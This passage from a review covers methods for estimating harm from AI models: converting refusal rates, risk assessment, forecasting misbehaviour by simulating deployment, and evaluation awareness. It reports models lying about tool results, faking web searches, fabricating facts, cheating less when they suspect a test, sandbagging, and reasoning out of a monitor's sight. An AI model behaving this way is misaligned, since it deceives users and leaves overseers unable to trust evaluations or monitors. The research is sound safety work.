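The converted figures still have no error bars, and the uncertainty is large for rare categories. The self-harm refusal rates are all multiples of 1/90, so they evidently come from 90 prompts, and Haiku's 97.8% means it failed to refuse two. The 95% interval for two failures in 90 is about 0.3% to 8%, which turns the 11 unrefused requests per million into a range of roughly 1 to 39. Claude 3 Sonnet refused all 90, so its converted frequency is zero. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could be as high as 3.3%, or 17 requests per million, so the data do not show that it is safer than Haiku on self-harm.

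The real uncertainty is larger still, because the 90 prompts are probably 30 originals in three versions, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. Zeng and colleagues wrote five to ten original prompts for each narrow category, then made two altered copies of each, one in an uncommon dialect and one that claimed the backing of an authority.

The benchmark's prompts also differ from what people type. Language models drafted them, human experts revised them, and the altered copies were designed to get past a model's safeguards. A real person in distress may spread the request over a long conversation. Zeng and colleagues gave an ambiguous answer half a point, but their refusal rate counts only full points, so a vague, harmless reply lowers the rate as much as detailed instructions would. The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts,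 and neither Zeng and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested this assumption.

The request rates also have problems. *WildChat* warns that its sample may lean toward toxic conversations, since free access without an account attracts some people who want to stay anonymous. The share of messages that a classifier flags also varies widely between collections of conversations. In *ShareChat* (2025), which covers five chatbot platforms, the average toxicity score was 0.041 on Claude and 0.009 on Perplexity. The results also depend on the classifier. One of the two used in *ShareChat* flagged more of the users' messages on four of the five platforms, and the other flagged more of the chatbots' replies on four of the five. A request rate measured on one service is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and the converted figure changes in direct proportion to that rate.

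Yu and colleagues did not compare their estimates with observed outcomes, but the WildChat logs allow a rough check. A classifier flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's replies as toxic, and the formula gives totals between 3.3% and 4.4% for the four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in the comparison. The matching order of magnitude is only mildly encouraging, because the request rates come from the same logs and the formula could not have given more than 6.9% even for a model that refused nothing. A flagged reply is also not the same as a failure to refuse.

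### From exposure to harm

An unrefused request is an exposure, but many exposures hurt nobody. An adult who asks for an explicit story and gets one may not be harmed. The benchmark also counts giving medical, legal or financial advice as a failure, and the Claude 3 models refused requests for such advice less than 20% of the time. Some of that advice would have been wrong, but some would have helped people who couldn't afford a professional.

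Severity can easily reverse the ranking in the table. Haiku answers about 1,000 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests, so self-harm is the greater risk if the average bad answer about it does more than 1,000 times as much damage as the average bad answer to a sexual request. Many people would say it does, since a bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. But nobody has measured this ratio, which affects the conclusion more than any of the measured figures.

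Yu and colleagues add severity in a worked example about copyright. It concerns a service with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests a day, or 3.65 million requests a year. They estimate the yearly cost of lawsuits as

requests × share that are attempts to extract protected text × failure rate × chance of a payout × size of the payout

= 3.65 million × 1% × 0.6% × 0.2% × $31,591 ≈ $14,000.

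Rounding every factor to a power of ten gives $10,000. The calculation is meant to illustrate the structure, and it does this well because each factor can be challenged separately.

The 1% is the share of all requests, on any subject, that use known tricks to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, so it is probably too high for copyright attempts alone. The 0.2% is the number of copyright lawsuits filed in the United States each year divided by the number of takedown notices. Most chatbot answers that reproduce a protected text will never lead to a notice, let alone a lawsuit, so this figure is also too high.

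The $31,591 payout is too low, however, because it is an average on a logarithmic scale. That average describes a typical award, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average. An award two standard deviations above the typical one on this scale is about $2.9 million. If awards follow a bell curve on the same scale, the ordinary average is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected cost rises to roughly $180,000. As in the reactor example, rare and very expensive cases account for most of the risk.

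A later version of the review has an example about American teenagers who use chatbots for mental-health advice. Yu and colleagues took the frequency of each problem from a national survey of young people, and experts set severity weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1 for four levels of need. A language model graded the chatbots' answers and matched an expert on 77% of a sample of 30. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused an injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave a below-standard answer 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because ChatGPT has an estimated 59% of the teenage users and Claude 3%.

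GPT-5.6 Sol's burden per conversation was about a third lower. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation, while a health agency deciding which company to call first needs the total. Neither figure is a count of teenagers who were harmed. The number of conversations is based on an assumed rate of use, and Yu and colleagues say that the burden is meant for setting priorities, not for estimating clinical outcomes.

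### Full risk assessments for AI systems

Converting a refusal rate fills in one branch of an event tree. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to adapt the whole method to AI. They give two reasons it does not transfer directly. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of a power grid from its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers left off the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues compare this to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

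Their assessors therefore start from a list of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of society it could affect, rather than a list of parts, and ask what could go wrong with each. They trace each hazard forward to possible harms, and trace the harms back to the features of the system that would make them possible. For each path they choose a likelihood and a severity from bands that are typically a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

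Jackson and colleagues compare two more proposals. In the first, by Malcolm Murray and colleagues in 2025, analysts pick representative scenarios, estimate today's risk from historical data, and then ask experts how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would add. A companion study applied this to cyberattacks. It considered whether AI would increase the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. With invented figures, 50 criminal groups that each make four attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage would cost their victims

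50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million = $20 million a year.

If AI raised these figures to 60 groups, five attempts and a 7.5% success rate, the loss would more than double to $45 million, even though none of the increases looks alarming by itself.

The second proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network can represent defenses as well as attacks. It gives the probability that harm will exceed a preset limit, at which point a regulator might order an audit or a developer might pause a release.

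Both methods have trouble when several inputs are wrong in the same direction. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an estimate is the product of five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 2^√5 ≈ 4.7. If all five errors are in the same direction, the factor is 2⁵ = 32. Modeling the dependencies is laborious because five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45.

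Experts are also scarce, so some researchers have asked language models to act as experts. Jackson and colleagues report that some of the models' estimates correlate well with human ones, but worry about circularity because the models making the estimates are closely related to the ones being assessed.

### Estimating events that have never happened

Flood models can be checked against flood records, but no such records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks or for AI systems that escape human control, so critics ask what a probability for such an event could be based on. Jackson and colleagues, who ran a workshop on the subject with 22 experts, accept much of this objection. A model cannot be shown to be valid until someone compares it with outcomes, but these models are meant to be used before the outcomes occur. The workshop did not resolve this problem.

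They reply that a risk model has to support a reasonable decision, which is a lower standard than predicting the future. Regulators and developers will decide whether to release a system with or without a risk estimate, and a written estimate that states its assumptions is easier to criticize than an unstated hunch. Where there is no failure history, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for an order of magnitude, which is less precise than a single probability.

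This is a good reason to do the exercise, but not to trust the resulting number. The true value can fall outside even a wide range, and a reader who sees "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000" may mistake the range for a measurement. Engineers have also relied on unconfirmed figures, such as aviation's billion-hour target, which no test has directly confirmed. But they had measured failure rates for pumps and valves and a fairly complete idea of how a pump can fail, while AI assessors usually have neither. Because assessors can model only some of the possible scenarios, Jackson and colleagues expect many current estimates to be lower bounds on the risk, which makes them risky to use as evidence that a system is safe enough to release.

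Analysts can partly check a risk estimate by varying each input to see how much the result changes. If it barely changes, an error in that input matters little. They can also build several models on different assumptions. Two models may give estimates of expected damage that differ tenfold but still show that the same safeguard would prevent more of it, which may be all a developer needs to know. But models that rely on the same experts or omit the same scenario will share the resulting errors.

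Validating each step separately would provide better evidence. Analysts cannot observe how often a chatbot's help leads to a catastrophe, but people ask for that help, and the model gives it, often enough to count. After release, a developer can compare its forecasts of both rates with its own traffic.

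## Forecasts of misbehaviour before release and rates observed afterwards

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave, then measured how often it did in OpenAI's own traffic. They call the method deployment simulation. Their study is a direct test of predictive validity, which few AI safety metrics have had.

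### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers start from conversations with the model people already use. They pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. If a user had been discussing a tax form with GPT-5.2, for example, GPT-5.4 would read the conversation so far and answer the latest question.

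An automated audit searches the new replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehavior. For each kind on their list, the researchers write instructions for an AI grader, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. They then freeze the forecast and the instructions. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it and compare the two rates. The replayed messages have the same mix of topics as recent real use, so the result doesn't need the weighting by request frequency that Yu and colleagues applied to refusal rates.

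Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven concern the content of a reply, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others concern honesty, such as lying about what a tool returned. All are rare. In GPT-5.4's traffic, graders flagged between 2 and 322 replies per 100,000, depending on the behavior.

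The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. On April 20, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from a more realistic simulation. The team did not look at the outcomes until April 21, so the new forecasts were still blind to the results.

### The direction of change

A developer about to release a model mostly wants to know which kinds of misbehavior will become more common. OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, uses real messages that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the 20 behaviors, which gives 27 changes to predict across the three models that followed GPT-5. In 13 of them, the observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so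 in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

Three of the six misses by the hard prompts concern extremism. Every model passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change each time, while the observed rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. It is fair to count the extremism misses, because a test that every model passes is useless for predicting change, but they account for much of the gap between the two methods.

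All 13 changes also turned out to be large, which a developer could not have known beforehand. Among the other 14, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, about what guessing would achieve. The simulation's accuracy when it forecasts a large change is more useful to know. In the published figures for these nine behaviors, the simulation forecast a change of 1.5-fold or more 12 times and got the direction right in 10.

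### The naive guess

The simulation also forecasts how often each behaviour occurs. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast at 15 or 6.7.

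These figures are best judged against a naive forecast the researchers also tried, which assumed that each behavior would be as common with GPT-5.4 as it had been with GPT-5.2. The table gives rates for nine of the 20 behaviors, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed (the naive guess) | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, observed | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
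| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Simulation |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | Simulation |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Naive guess |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Naive guess |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Naive guess |
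| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Naive guess |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 21 times too low. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviors.

The 0.91 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. For GPT-5.4, the correlation with observed rates, calculated from the published figures for all 20 behaviors, is 0.88 for the simulated rates and 0.87 for the naive guess. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both. Fabricated facts are over 100 times as common as remarks about being tested, so a forecaster who knows only that common behaviors will stay common and rare ones rare will get a high correlation. Someone who predicted this July's temperatures in 60 cities from last July's would also get a high correlation without knowing anything about this year's weather.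 Weather forecasters therefore judge a method by its skill, which is its improvement over a simple guess like this.

Williams and colleagues measured the improvement with a score that penalizes surprising outcomes. If the grader flags *K* of *N* replies and the forecast rate was *p*, then

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*.

For calculator hacking, the simulation's forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 gives a loss of about 0.0039 and the naive guess of 11.0 gives 0.0033, so the naive guess is more accurate. The researchers averaged the difference in loss over the behaviors and tested whether the simulation's loss was lower. They ran the test on the original forecasts, on the revised ones, and again after seeing the outcomes and correcting two errors in the comparison figures. A smaller p-value is stronger evidence that the simulation's loss was lower.

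| Forecasts | p-value against the naive guess | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse. One changed the registered GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts from 74 per 100,000 to the correct 267.7. The error had made the naive guess look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues say the results do not support their main hypothesis, that the simulation beats the naive guess. They also say the p-value of 0.047 for the comparison with hard prompts should not count as confirmation, because they calculated it after seeing the outcomes.

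The simulation may still be useful despite this result, because a few common behaviors largely determine the average loss. If fabricated facts had been left out of the comparison, the simulation would have had a lower average loss than the naive guess. Its predictions were also closer than the naive guess for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

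Nobody knows in advance which behaviors the simulation will forecast better than the naive guess. For eight behaviors, the simulation forecast a rate at least 1.5 times higher or lower than GPT-5.2's observed rate. Its forecast was closer than the naive guess for four of them and further off for the other four. A developer who had replaced GPT-5.2's rate with the simulated one whenever the two differed a lot would have had a better forecast for lying about tools and a worse one for fabricated facts.

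The simulation probably predicts direction better than rates because a direction comes from comparing two simulations, and an error that affects both equally cancels out. For hate, both simulated rates were too low, but the simulated increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was 1.8-fold and the real increase was 2.2-fold. Drug researchers also validate a surrogate endpoint by comparing changes, testing across many trials whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the clinical outcome. The evidence for the simulation covers only three releases.

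### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer real conversations that it had already answered. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the simulated and observed rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without the simulation errors, the worst forecast would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on a tool, which a simulation has to imitate as well as the model.

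Another part of the error comes from using old conversations, since people may ask a new model for different things. This part was smaller, perhaps because the versions of GPT-5 are similar. A model with a new ability could attract requests that no old conversation contains.

The observed rates are also unstable. For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI changes ChatGPT's hidden instructions, and people's use of it changes with the season. This variation limits how accurate any forecast of a single rate can be. It also makes the naive guess hard to beat, because a new model often changes the rate by less than the ordinary drift does. Williams and colleagues suggest that replaying only the most recent conversations would reduce the error.

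### One grader for forecast and outcome

GPT-5 graded both the simulated replies and the real ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies contain a dangerous lie, and the grader detects half of them. It will flag 50 in the simulation and 50 after the release, so the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high. False alarms can also hide an error. If 10 of every 100,000 replies are bad and the grader flags them all, plus one in every 10,000 clean replies, it will flag about 20 both times.

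Using the same grader for both rates can also hide changes in misbehaviour. If GPT-5.4 had learned to mislead users in a way that the grader, GPT-5, does not detect, the simulated and observed rates would both fall. The developer would conclude that the new model was more honest and that the method had predicted the improvement.

Using one grader was reasonable for the narrower question of whether the simulation reproduces real traffic, because two graders might disagree for reasons unrelated to the simulation. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, and describe their rates as the output of procedures that may be imperfect. The reference measure is therefore graded behavior rather than harm. A person who receives a made-up fact may notice it, ignore it or act on it, and the study doesn't track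 which of these happens.

Developers should check the judge in an offline test against human labels. Doing the same for the grader would take a lot of labeling because these behaviors are so rare. A random sample of 10,000 replies would contain only one or two examples of help with violent crime.

### Agents and very rare failures

The main comparison covers only ordinary ChatGPT conversations. It excludes OpenAI's coding agent Codex, business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers simulated only one reply per conversation, so the method can miss harm that builds up over many turns, though simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early tests.

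Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change the world around them. If a new model decides to delete a file or send an email, researchers can't let it do so on a live system, since that could cause the harm they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model generate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. A separate model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from random guessing, after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to outside services.

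When GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding tasks in this way, its rates of misbehavior roughly matched the real ones. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories. They give no observed rates for GPT-5.5, so this forecast remains untested.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one, but a service that handles a billion would have about 100 such failures. Replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the skewed sample could help, but only if the old conversations contain whatever triggers the failure.

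Researchers found no new kinds of misbehavior when they audited GPT-5.4's real traffic, and they infer that no new kind occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000. This assumes that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence that it is sensitive enough is one case, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which the audit would have caught before release if OpenAI had been running it then.

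### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outsiders can't run this test as described because they don't have OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100,000 conversations from *WildChat*, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold with recent private data to 2.44-fold with WildChat. Using the public data, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but far from dependable.

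Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between the *WildChat* rates and the real ones was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. For each behavior, they also ranked the five models by *WildChat* rate and by real rate, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57. This is better evidence than a correlation across behaviors, because knowing that some behaviors are more common than others doesn't help a forecaster rank the models. For six agent-related behaviors, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most *WildChat* conversations are short and involve no tools.

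Outsiders also can't usually read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Withholding these notes from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviors only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. Errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one would expect, because a grader can't identify concealed uncertainty without evidence that the model was unsure.

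Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. This surprised Sheahan and Carroll, who expected everyday chats and high-stakes scenarios to measure different things. They suggest that both may reflect general quality, in which case Petri's overall score is less informative about high-stakes behavior than it seems. Both sets of scores also improved over time, so some of the agreement may come from newer models doing better on everything.

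An OpenAI model judged OpenAI's competitors, and Sheahan and Carroll admit that it may have been "marking its own homework". A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Models that notice a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens every metric that developers calculate before release, from refusal rates to agent reliability scores, because a model that notices a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of replies when it suspects nothing and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it sees through 99% of test items, the measured rate will be

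0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.11%.

If it also suspects a test in 5% of real conversations, its real rate will be

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96%,

nearly nine times as high. Repeating the test won't reveal the problem, because the model will recognize it again.

Deployment simulation may reduce this effect because it uses real messages. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation was a test. They also used monitors to search the model's chain of thought for remarks about a safety test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about who is checking the work and how.

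| Signal of evaluation awareness | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model labels it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model writes that it is in a safety test | 1.2–26.8% (safety tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The model labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, and all three signals occurred in these conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of their real rates. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the conventional tests recognizable. Most of the real conversations that the model mislabeled as tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with homework.

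These results show how often the model could recognize a test or mentioned one, but not how much its behavior changed as a result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. The test checked whether a coding agent respects warnings. According to Infobae's news report on the study, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in comparable real use, and the agents wrote that they were being tested in 57–84% of the test cases and 5–24% of the real ones.

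The agents' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material they were reading, probably because they took the genuine warnings for part of an attack. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling agents only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real cases, but this experiment didn't depend on the match.

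Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank them even though it greatly underestimated their success rates.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task on which they could cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one unusually obvious test, and peralice calls the results tentative. If they hold up, a developer who had found that such hints hardly affected Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

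Developers publish figures for how often models notice tests, but estimates of the effect on their scores are harder to find. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic looked at signals inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during its safety audit and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company also warns of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

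The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In it, AISI reports that its pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system.

One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning on hard problems, and AISI found that they can now do more of that reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. 凤凰网 also reports that AISI found models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether a monitor is watching them. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write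 in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

This also weakens deployment simulation, because several of its graders read the chain of thought. For example, they count a fact as fabricated only if the chain of thought indicates that it is false. One of the 20 tracked behaviors is writing that a conversation is a test, and its rate fell from 10.3 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast 2.7 for GPT-5.4, one of its best results. GPT-5.4 may have suspected tests less often, or it may have suspected them just as often but written it down less often. The forecast would have been equally accurate in either case.
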